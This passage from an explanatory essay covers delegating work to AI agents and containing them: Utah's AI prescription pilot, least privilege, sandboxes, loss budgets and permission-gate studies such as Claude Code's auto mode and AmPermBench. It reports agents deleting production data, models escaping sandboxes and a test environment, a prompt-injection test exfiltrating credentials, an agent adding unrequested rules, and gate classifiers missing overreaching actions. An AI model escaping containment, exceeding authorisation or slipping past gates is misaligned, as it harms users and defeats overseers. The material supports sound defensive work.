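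Herrmann and colleagues assume that the principal and the agent each choose whatever has the highest expected value according to their own beliefs, and revise those beliefs by the rules of probability. They also assume the agent knows its own beliefs and values. They concede that real AI systems rarely fit this description, but argue that if delegation is difficult even with such an agent, it will be harder with one whose goals nobody can inspect.

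They first ask when a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision. If the principal and agent share the same values, the principal must "totally trust" the agent: for any quantity, on learning that the agent expects it to be at least t, the principal must also expect it to be at least t. An agent that wants what its principal wants but mistakes a production database for a test copy fails this condition. If their values may differ, the requirement is stricter. For any two actions, if the principal would prefer one after learning all of the agent's beliefs and values, the agent must prefer it too.

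Delegating a particular kind of task requires much less. Herrmann and colleagues simplify every decision to accepting or refusing a gamble. They score each decision-maker by the expected losses from wrong decisions minus the expected gains from right ones, and the principal delegates if the agent's score is no higher than the principal's own.

In one example, a box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. Alice can open it and receive that amount, or leave it closed. Opening it loses $12.50 on average, so on her own she would leave it closed. If she delegates the choice to Bob, he can rule out one of the wrong amounts before deciding. His values differ from hers because he is more risk-averse, but his choices would still earn her about $23 on average. Alice should delegate if he charges less than that.

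Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should delegate to Bob for a $50 fee, but at that price she would lose about $27 on average. They make the mistake of subtracting the fee from the contents of every box. A refused box containing −$400 then counts as a $450 loss avoided, while Alice's own score uses the original amounts. Their general point still holds, because a misaligned agent with better information can be worth hiring at a lower fee.

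Another example varies only which options each person can reach. Alice and Bob have the same values and beliefs, but Alice has access to three boxes, while Bob has access to those three and two better ones. If each picks at random from the boxes they can reach, Alice's pick is worth $0.67 on average and Bob's is worth $1.90. Alice would therefore gain by delegating even if Bob charged her a dollar.

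Reach can also make delegation worse, as Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge. The PocketOS agent's stray token gave it an option that its principal never intended it to have. A principal can remove such options by narrowing an agent's access, without changing the agent's values. The scores are averages, so they don't replace the worst-loss limit.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether it can widen an AI system's authority in stages. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced a pilot in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*). The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive regulations for such tests. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports 192 eligible drugs for chronic conditions such as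 high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (April 2026) sets out the terms. Doctronic's software can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complex cases to a physician. Its authority grows over three phases. Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, reports the size of each phase from the contract.

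| Phase | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Review every renewal soon after the software issues it |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Review a random sample |

Accounts of phase 2 differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases, which would be far weaker oversight than the state's letter describes. The speed of the reviews also matters, because a physician who finds a dangerous renewal after two days can stop most of a 90-day supply but can't undo the doses the patient has already taken.

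In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They were worried about side effects and drug interactions, and the board's head said its members had learned of the pilot from the news (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Associated Press). The state replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still approving every renewal, and noted that it could change or cancel the pilot if the results fell short of safety benchmarks. This is a good answer for phase 1, but much of the board's concern is about what happens when physicians stop approving every renewal.

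The results from the first five months are mildly encouraging. According to Fierce Healthcare, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information, which a second physician usually thought was unnecessary. The software declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions too cautious. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefits yet, and outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit.

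The phases are too small to rule out rare harm. If none of the first 250 patients suffers serious harm, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.2%. If none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases does, the bound falls to 0.24%, which still allows 240 serious harms among 100,000 patients. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may well help patients whom it wrongly turns away, but the earlier results would then come from a more cautious system than the one in use.

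Doctronic's pilot was still in phase 1 seven months after its launch. Utah has meanwhile extended the approach to other kinds of care. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists three pilots added in October, covering first prescriptions for acne, more refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. All three could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The acne pilot also begins under physicians' oversight and has three stages of review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). But it lets software issue first prescriptions, which Doctronic's agreement explicitly rules out, and the results from Doctronic's first five months come only from renewals that physicians reviewed.

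### Decisions that some people would never delegate

Utah's approach assumes that a good enough record can justify more authority. Many people reject that assumption for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

Asaro (2012), in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that killing someone can be justified only if a human has considered whether that person should die. On this view, it would be wrong to use even an autonomous weapon that never misidentified anyone. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon, because neither its programmer nor its commander chose the target. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on any whose effects nobody can adequately predict, with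 restrictions on the rest.

On the other side, Arkin (2010) argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they don't have to shoot first to protect themselves and don't act out of fear or revenge. If Arkin is right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Militaries also point out that a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time to approve each interception. The Red Cross proposal would not ban such defences, because they target objects, so the sharpest disagreement is about weapons that attack people.

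Better accuracy would answer Arkin's question but not Asaro's, which is about who decides. But even someone who cares only about outcomes has strong reasons to refuse to delegate for now. A wrongful death cannot be undone, an enemy will try to deceive the weapon, and one shared fault could affect thousands of weapons at once. No peacetime test could show that such failures are rare enough.

It is also unclear what counts as delegating the decision. A commander who sends a weapon to attack any tank in a valley for the next hour has made a decision, but hasn't chosen the individual targets. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't necessarily mean that a person must approve each target.

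Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. They set up a formal group of experts, which first met in 2017, and later asked it to work out elements of an international instrument and report to a review conference in 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have opposed a binding treaty.

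## Containment by limiting what agents can reach and lose

Containment holds an agent to what its principal allows by setting limits outside the model on what the agent can reach, change or spend. A contained agent may still try to delete a database, but the attempt fails because its credentials don't work there or the network blocks the request.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* uses the term "blast radius" for the damage an agent could do. Better training makes failures rarer, but the blast radius grows as companies give agents more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

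### Why a written rule is not containment

The PocketOS agent had a rule against destructive commands, and the Replit agent had an order to change nothing. Such rules are only text in the model's input. The model will usually follow them, but nothing forces it to. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) points out that they give no protection once an attacker controls the model.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared a one-page file of rules with a gate, a simple non-AI filter between the agents and a simulated service. Three coding agents worked on small projects that each contained a temptation, such as a powerful access token in a file the task didn't require. Dhuri had turned off the agents' own permission prompts. An agent tried something forbidden in 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked every attempt.

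That is too few attempts to show whether the rules made the agents more obedient. Also, because of an error in Dhuri's script, both groups always ran with the gate. One result suggests that rules help. In all five runs without the file, one agent used an access token it had found in the project. In five runs with the file, it tried this once, and the gate stopped it.

The file also led one agent to add a requirement that nobody had asked for, because the agent read a line about repeated requests more strictly than the others did. Its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other agents' rates barely changed.

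Training can also make an agent more restrained. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to use no more authority than a task requires, which lowered the rate at which it exceeded that authority by about seven percentage points. They conclude that such training doesn't replace permission gates and sandboxes. Rules and training are worth having because they make unwanted attempts rarer, but the worst loss depends on what happens when an agent makes one anyway.

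### Least privilege

Dhuri's gate relied on a list of forbidden requests written in advance. Under least privilege, the system instead grants the agent only the access its task requires and refuses everything else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that this access should change as the task does, and that any increase should need explicit authorisation.

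*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle at several levels. Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop. It has a refund tool but no tool for deleting accounts, and it can use the refund tool only after it has found a matching order. The tool pays at most $100, and only to the card that the customer used. The agent sees only the last four digits of that card. If it starts a second agent to read customers' emails, that agent can't issue refunds.

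These limits reduce the possible damage from all four causes of unwanted action, because an agent can't use access it doesn't have, whatever its reasons. They help least with mistakes within the permitted scope, so the shop's agent can still refund $100 to the wrong customer.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries wrote together, illustrates what happens when access is too broad. A company gives an agent permission to write anywhere on its computers so it can install security updates. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is far more cautious than many companies already are.

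Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the access they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

Under least privilege, agents sometimes lack a permission they need. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested least privilege on tasks from a fictional company with 15 kinds of permission. The measure of access gave the riskiest permissions three times the weight of the safest. Limiting each agent to what its department might need removed 27.9% of the weighted access. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted which permissions the task required raised the reduction to 84.4%.

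But 21% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed, so they would have failed or gone back to a person. A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reduced this to 11%, but it granted an unnecessary permission on 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model. Neither model met the standard Noyan had set beforehand, that fewer than 10% of tasks be missing a needed permission. The 84.4% figure also overstates the system's performance because it counts the removal of permissions the agent needed, so a system that removed every permission would score 100%.

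These results come from only 100 test tasks, none of which included an attacker. An attacker might gain extra permissions by getting text into the task description. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) addresses this by giving different sources different authority. For example, a user's explicit request can determine where a file goes, but text in a document the agent reads should not. In this system, a language model drafts short-lived permissions for the task, and ordinary software checks them before any action takes effect.

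### Credentials tied to one task

Short-lived credentials add a time limit to least privilege. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing permanent passwords and tokens with ones that expire when the job is complete. If the token in the PocketOS case had expired after the job Crane created it for, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it.

Expiry mainly limits overeager agents that go looking for credentials, attackers who steal them, and models that might save one for their own purposes. It does little to prevent honest mistakes while the token is valid. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a 15-minute token would have left ample time for it. Expiry can also interrupt a long job, perhaps after the agent has changed only half of the records. Somebody has to run the service that issues the tokens, and if it fails, the agents that depend on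 it stop working.

A stronger measure is to keep credentials out of the agent's reach. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a Linux configuration that hides the user's cloud credentials file from the agent's commands, so any attempt to read it fails with "No such file or directory". Programs that need a credential run outside the restricted environment.

Hiding a credential from the agent prevents the agent from copying it but not from misusing the service behind it. If an outside program will delete any code repository the agent names, hiding the program's token doesn't protect the repositories, so the credential still needs narrow permissions.

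### Separate test and production systems

At Replit, development and production shared one database, so an agent could only test changes on live data. Separating the two mostly limits the damage from honest mistakes. If an agent treats its database as a test copy, and can reach only a test copy, a mistaken deletion wastes only the time needed to make a new copy. Separation also leaves less for an overeager agent to damage.

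The two systems need separate credentials as well as separate data. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the stray token worked in production too.

A test copy is less useful than the real system because it goes out of date and may lack the unusual records that cause problems. Copying customers' details into it also creates a second place where those details can leak. Some work, such as repairing a live fault, has to happen in production. Read-only access is often a good compromise. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one with write access. But an agent that can read private records can still disclose them, so read-only access also needs limits on where the agent can send data.

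### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the operating system controls which files and network connections a program can use. Anthropic uses three kinds. On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files. Claude Code works on the user's machine, in a sandbox that by default lets it write only in the project folder and blocks the network. Claude Cowork, a product for office work, runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) and can reach only the folders the user has shared with it.

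A sandbox protects what is outside it from all four causes, but an agent can still ruin anything inside it, such as a shared folder. Cowork has a setting that lets the agent write files but not delete them. This helps, but overwriting a file may destroy its contents as thoroughly as deleting it.

The drawbacks of isolation depend on its strength. The temporary container is very safe, but an agent that can't access the user's files is of limited use. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so when the machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Anthropic later moved the agent's main program outside, so that only the code the agent runs stayed inside. Customers' security software still couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so customers had to rely on logs exported afterwards. But sandboxing also reduced permission requests in Claude Code by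 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that could do little harm.

Network limits matter because nobody can recall data once it has left the system. In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, there was little to mark them as an attack. Anthropic concluded that the only reliable defence was to block the connection and keep the credential file out of Claude's reach.

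An agent that can reach only approved addresses can still leak data. Anthropic's Cowork has to contact the company's servers to work, so its network filter allowed that traffic. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers, because the filter checked only the destination. Anthropic now also checks which account a request belongs to. Approving an address gives the agent access to whatever services are available there, so each address needs the same scrutiny as a new tool. A very short list of approved addresses is safer, but it stops the agent from reading documentation or installing software that the task may require.

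Anthropic reports that widely used isolation software held up in its products, while the parts Anthropic had built itself sometimes failed. It has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, the kind of overeager behaviour a sandbox should contain. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to stay inside a test environment broke into Hugging Face, which is further evidence that a principal should test isolation before relying on it.

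### Separating planning from execution

An agent that reads email and holds the company's payment credentials is a tempting target for attackers. One remedy is to separate planning from execution. The planner reads, reasons and proposes actions but cannot carry them out. A validator checks each proposal before it reaches a separate program, which holds the credentials and executes it. The idea comes from older security software. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, separates the part that handles connections from unknown users from the small part that has special privileges.

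Fokou built such a system for agents. Its validator applies fixed rules first and passes harder cases to a trained classifier or a language model. The test assumed that an attacker already controlled the planner, so Fokou sent 280 harmful actions directly to the validator. It blocked all but three (98.9%) and reportedly refused no legitimate actions. The strictest setting blocked all 280. By the 3/n rule, zero misses in 280 attempts is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1%. That estimate applies only if real attacks resemble the test cases, and an attacker who knows the rules will look for actions they don't cover.

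This separation is most useful against prompt injection and a model with a goal of its own, because control of the planner no longer gives control of the tools. It is less useful against honest mistakes. If the planner proposes deleting a storage volume that it wrongly believes is a test copy, the proposal looks normal unless the validator can check what the volume contains.

This design makes the agent less flexible because the agent has to work through a fixed set of well-defined actions. The restriction is there because the validator can check "refund order 4417" much more easily than a 60-line script. Letting the agent propose any script restores most of its flexibility, but the validator then has to work out what the script will do.

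### When permitted actions add up

All of these limits apply to one agent or one action at a time, so none of them caps the total loss. The simplest response is to cap total spending, but a cap based on face value counts a $20,000 order that the company can cancel the same as a $20,000 payment that it will never get back.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) instead proposes a cap on residual loss, which is the loss that remains after refunds, cancellations and other compensating actions. Before an action takes effect, trusted software identifies its type and charges a high quantile of its residual loss against the cap. The paper uses the 95th percentile (the 95% value at risk). The agent does not set the charge, and if the software can't identify an action, it uses the possible type with the highest charge.

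The software then checks three accounts: one for the agent, one for the workflow it belongs to, and one for the tenant, meaning the organisation that owns them all. An action with charge c can go ahead only if, in every account,

reserved + committed + c ≤ budget.

If an action would put any account over its budget, the software denies it or refers it to somebody who can approve an exception. Otherwise the software reserves c in all three accounts at once, so that two agents can't both spend the last $10,000. The reservation becomes a committed charge when the action goes through, and if the action is cancelled, the software releases the reservation. The budgets refill after a set period, such as a day.

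### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested this in a simulation of 50 agents that buy supplies for one company. Each agent can place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate a residual loss of $250,000 a day. On a normal day the agents buy independently and stay within the daily limit. Then a supplier's price alert gives all of them a reason to buy at the same time.

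In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, and the 95th-percentile loss is 52%. A $20,000 order therefore has an expected residual loss of $5,000 and uses $10,400 of the budget. The budget has room for 24 such orders, which would lose $120,000 on average, and the 25th is denied. Without the budget, the agents might place 120 such orders, between two and three each, and lose $600,000 on average.

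The simulated results were close to these figures. The researchers also tested a circuit breaker, which stops all purchases once the observed loss reaches the limit.

| Control | Average loss, as a multiple of the $250,000 limit |
|---|---|
| Checks on each order and each agent's order rate | 2.4 |
| Circuit breaker that sees losses 50 time steps late | 2.2 |
| Circuit breaker that sees losses immediately | 1.03 |
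| Irreversibility budget | 0.48 |

The individual checks approved every purchase, and the fleet exceeded the limit in all 300 runs. With correct charges, the budget never exceeded it.

The circuit breaker acts too late because it reacts to losses from orders that have already gone through. With immediate information it overshot by only 3%, which many companies would accept. But the rush of buying lasted 50 steps, so with a 50-step delay most of the orders went through before the breaker received information about their cost. Real companies often learn the residual loss even later, for example when a supplier refuses a refund the following week.

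With 1,000 agents, the individual checks let through a loss of 48 times the limit. The ratio rose 20-fold, mostly because the fleet was 20 times as large and the limit was still $250,000. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably have a higher limit, but the result is a good warning for a company that adds agents one at a time and never looks at the total.

The budget also reduced the damage from an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into many small ones. The individual checks let all of it through, while the budget allowed $459,000. Capping each agent at 5% of the budget reduced that to $200,000.

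The budget provided this safety by refusing 86% of the orders in the rush, even though each agent had a good reason to place them. Once the budget was spent, it also blocked routine orders until the next refill. Doubling the budget let more of the rush through but exceeded the company's limit in up to a third of runs. Allowing an outside authority to approve up to 50 extra actions per period worked better. It restored 93% of the orders after the rush and added $75,000 of exposure, which someone had knowingly accepted.

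### Wrong prices and hidden correlation

The budget guarantees only that total charges stay within the limit. If the charges are too low, the losses can be much larger. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler set every charge at half its correct value, the fleet's losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs, with no sign of trouble in the accounts. Charges four times too high were safe but let through only 5% of the value the agents wanted to spend. When colluding agents got final transfers classified as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs.

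Correlated losses can exceed the budget even when each charge is right on an ordinary day. Suppose the event that makes every agent buy also makes suppliers refuse cancellations, so the company recovers 25% of an order instead of 75%. The 24 orders that fit within the budget now lose $15,000 each, or $360,000 in total. In the simulation, a shock of this kind pushed losses past the limit in 59% of runs. Raising the charges after detecting the shock helped only if detection was almost immediate. With a delay of ten time steps, raising them was no better than doing nothing.

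Such correlation seems realistic. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined public records from a security benchmark in which agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the agents took the same external action in response.

A budget based on the 95th-percentile loss can also miss rare catastrophes. Agent B in the earlier example had a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million on each task and lost nothing 98% of the time. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so its tasks would use none of the budget and it could run any number of them. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler note that their design would also work with other measures of risk. Charging the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases would put each task at $1 million, so a $250,000 limit would block it. But the principal would have to know that the catastrophe was possible, and often they don't. The budget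 is better suited to losses that are individually moderate and fairly well understood, such as purchases, while narrow access remains the main protection against a single disastrous action.

The results for the purchasing agents come from a simulation in which the distribution of losses was chosen in advance, so the correct charges could be calculated. They don't show whether a real company could price its agents' actions as accurately.

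### Knight Capital and limits on trading

Finance has more experience with this problem, because trading software can also place thousands of individually acceptable orders in minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened when a broker's limits weren't connected to its software.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock market. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained an old function. On 1 August, a new type of order accidentally activated that function, which no longer detected when an order was complete and so kept sending orders. While filling 212 small customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

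Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares accumulated, but nothing stopped new orders when the account went over. A written rule in an agent's prompt has much the same weakness. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, sent no alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where they came from.

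The US market access rule already required better controls. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), brokers must have controls designed to prevent orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds "in the aggregate". The check must happen before the order reaches the market and cover the firm's total exposure, as in the irreversibility budget. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

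Despite the rule, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, still finds failings, which it lists in its guidance *Market Access Rule*. Some firms set limits at unreasonable levels or don't return them to normal after a temporary increase. Others rely on several separate controls without considering the total.

Limiting losses is harder for people who delegate to AI agents than for trading firms, because a share has a current market price and a deleted customer record doesn't. A company can still limit quantities, for instance by blocking its agents from collectively deleting more than 500 records or emailing more than 100 customers in a day.

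## Review before an action takes effect, by people and by software

A contained agent can still make mistakes within its permissions, so some actions also need a gate, a check that an action must pass before it takes effect. A person may read a prompt and click "approve", or software may decide instead. How well a gate works depends on its miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and on the share of harmless actions it blocks.

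### Why approval turns into a habit

A coding agent that requests approval for every command may do so hundreds of times a day. Almost all the commands are harmless, so careful reading seldom changes the user's decision. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the user spends ten seconds reviewing each command, that is nearly three hours of review for every dangerous command.

People also miss things more often when those things rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

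Even an attentive reader may not be able to judge a command from its text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean && make", which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one version of the example, the command removes only the build folder, and in another, the same command removes the source code and the project's entire history.

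Many users respond by turning the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Users who still get prompts approve 97% of them. This doesn't prove they are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every action were safe. Finding out whether users read the prompts requires showing them a prompt they should refuse.

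### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did nothing dangerous, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

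The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, the software that can approve actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it let through. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same throughout.

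The sample is large enough that chance is a minor worry (the 95% interval for the testers is roughly 12% to 16%). The setting is a bigger worry, because the code wasn't the testers' own and they could reasonably assume that a paid study wouldn't let them destroy anything valuable. Someone who has to approve a deletion in their own company's database would presumably read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes the testers' result more striking but probably overstates how well the software would recognise less obvious dangers. Testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, so fatigue might not explain the whole decline.

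Anthropic was also testing its own product, a week before making it the default on several plans. The study is good evidence that people who approve by habit catch very little, but it is much weaker evidence about how well a person reviews one important action with time to think.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Of the sessions in which a person approved the actions, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

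These are shares of flagged sessions only, which could be misleading. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the rates across all sessions would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and auto mode would be slightly worse. Users also choose their own mode and may choose differently for different kinds of work.

People seem to review plans much more critically than individual prompts. Claude Code can describe what it intends to do before it changes anything, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Plans come up less often and are written in terms of the user's goal, so they are easier to judge. But many rejections are probably about taste, such as wanting a different design, so the 39% rate doesn't show that people would notice one dangerous step in a long plan.

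### How auto mode checks an action

In auto mode, an action goes through up to four steps.

1. Tools that only read, such as a file search, run without a check. So do specific commands that the user has allowed in advance, such as a code formatter. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, for example to run any Python program, because they would let almost anything skip the check.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, on the grounds that users can review them through version control.
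3. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, goes to a classifier, which is a second language model. It gives a quick yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons through the case and makes the final decision.

After a block, the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

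The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved it. The company left out tool output to defend against prompt injection, and a separate program scans that output and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Adding both kinds of text also made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to read. But if an agent cancels "job abc123", which the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

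Judging only an agent's actions may also remain effective for longer than reading its visible reasoning, because the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that such reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for oversight.

### The results from March 2026

Anthropic published its first results when it introduced auto mode in March 2026.

| Test | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
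|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cut false alarms about twentyfold but made misses two to three times as common. That trade-off makes sense for everyday coding, where constant interruptions would lead people to turn the gate off, but it may be wrong for irreversible actions. The company described earlier, whose agents take about 80 irreversible actions a day, could use the quick filter alone for those. If the 8.5% false-alarm rate held for them, the filter would wrongly stop about seven a day, few enough for a person to review.

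Anthropic's 17% estimate of the remaining risk is imprecise. It represents about nine misses out of 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the quick filter, which could make the results look better than they would on new cases.

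In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the history on the shared server. The user asked for a cleanup but never mentioned overwriting anything. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no version that fixed this without drawbacks that outweighed the benefits.

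### The AmPermBench stress test

In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues tested this weakness directly in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each request has a clear purpose but often an unclear scope. For example, one user writes that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", but other people have jobs with similar names. For every request, the researchers listed in advance which items the agent was allowed to touch.

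Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled the requests in auto mode, in isolated simulations. It attempted 253 changes, 142 of which went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Route | Unauthorised actions let through | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| **All actions** | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

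Auto mode missed the file edits because it is built on the assumption that dangerous actions happen in the shell. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing stored files, it used the tool it had to open the file that listed them and delete entries. Ji and colleagues don't think it was trying to evade the gate.

The classifier also let through 70% of the unauthorised actions it did check. Even if it had checked the file edits and performed equally well on them, the overall miss rate would still have been about 70%.

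The gate did worst on narrow requests. It missed 94% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target and 78% when it covered a broad range, although Ji and colleagues warn that the mix of tasks explains part of this difference. A command that deletes one wrong item looks more routine than one that deletes dozens, and the PocketOS deletion was a single request for a single volume.

Overall, the gate helped only a little. The share of tasks the agent completed safely rose from 29.7% with no gate to 32.8% with auto mode.

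### Why the miss rates differ so much

The published miss rates for auto mode run from about 6% to 81%.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks, March 2026 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, August 2026 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions, March 2026 | 17% |
| Actions beyond an ambiguous request, April 2026 | 81% |

Most of the spread probably comes from the actions tested, though the software versions also differ. Sending a password file to a stranger is suspicious whoever asked for it, but whether cancelling a job is harmful depends on whether it belongs to the user or a colleague. AmPermBench put permitted and forbidden items side by side, and telling them apart often requires information from tool output, which the classifier doesn't receive. Ji and colleagues say their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests measure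 different workloads.

AmPermBench is also artificial. Its simulated jobs and stored files existed only as entries in files inside the project folder, so editing a file had the same effect as running a command. That isn't true in most software projects, but many companies do manage servers and permissions through files that other software then applies, and they do face this gap. The researchers also tested only one model, ran each request once, and used another model to judge the actions, though a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

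A principal should therefore ask which of these tests most resembles their own work. If the company with about three serious failures a year put a gate in front of every action, a 17% miss rate would leave about one failure every two years, while an 81% miss rate would leave more than two a year.

### What changed afterwards

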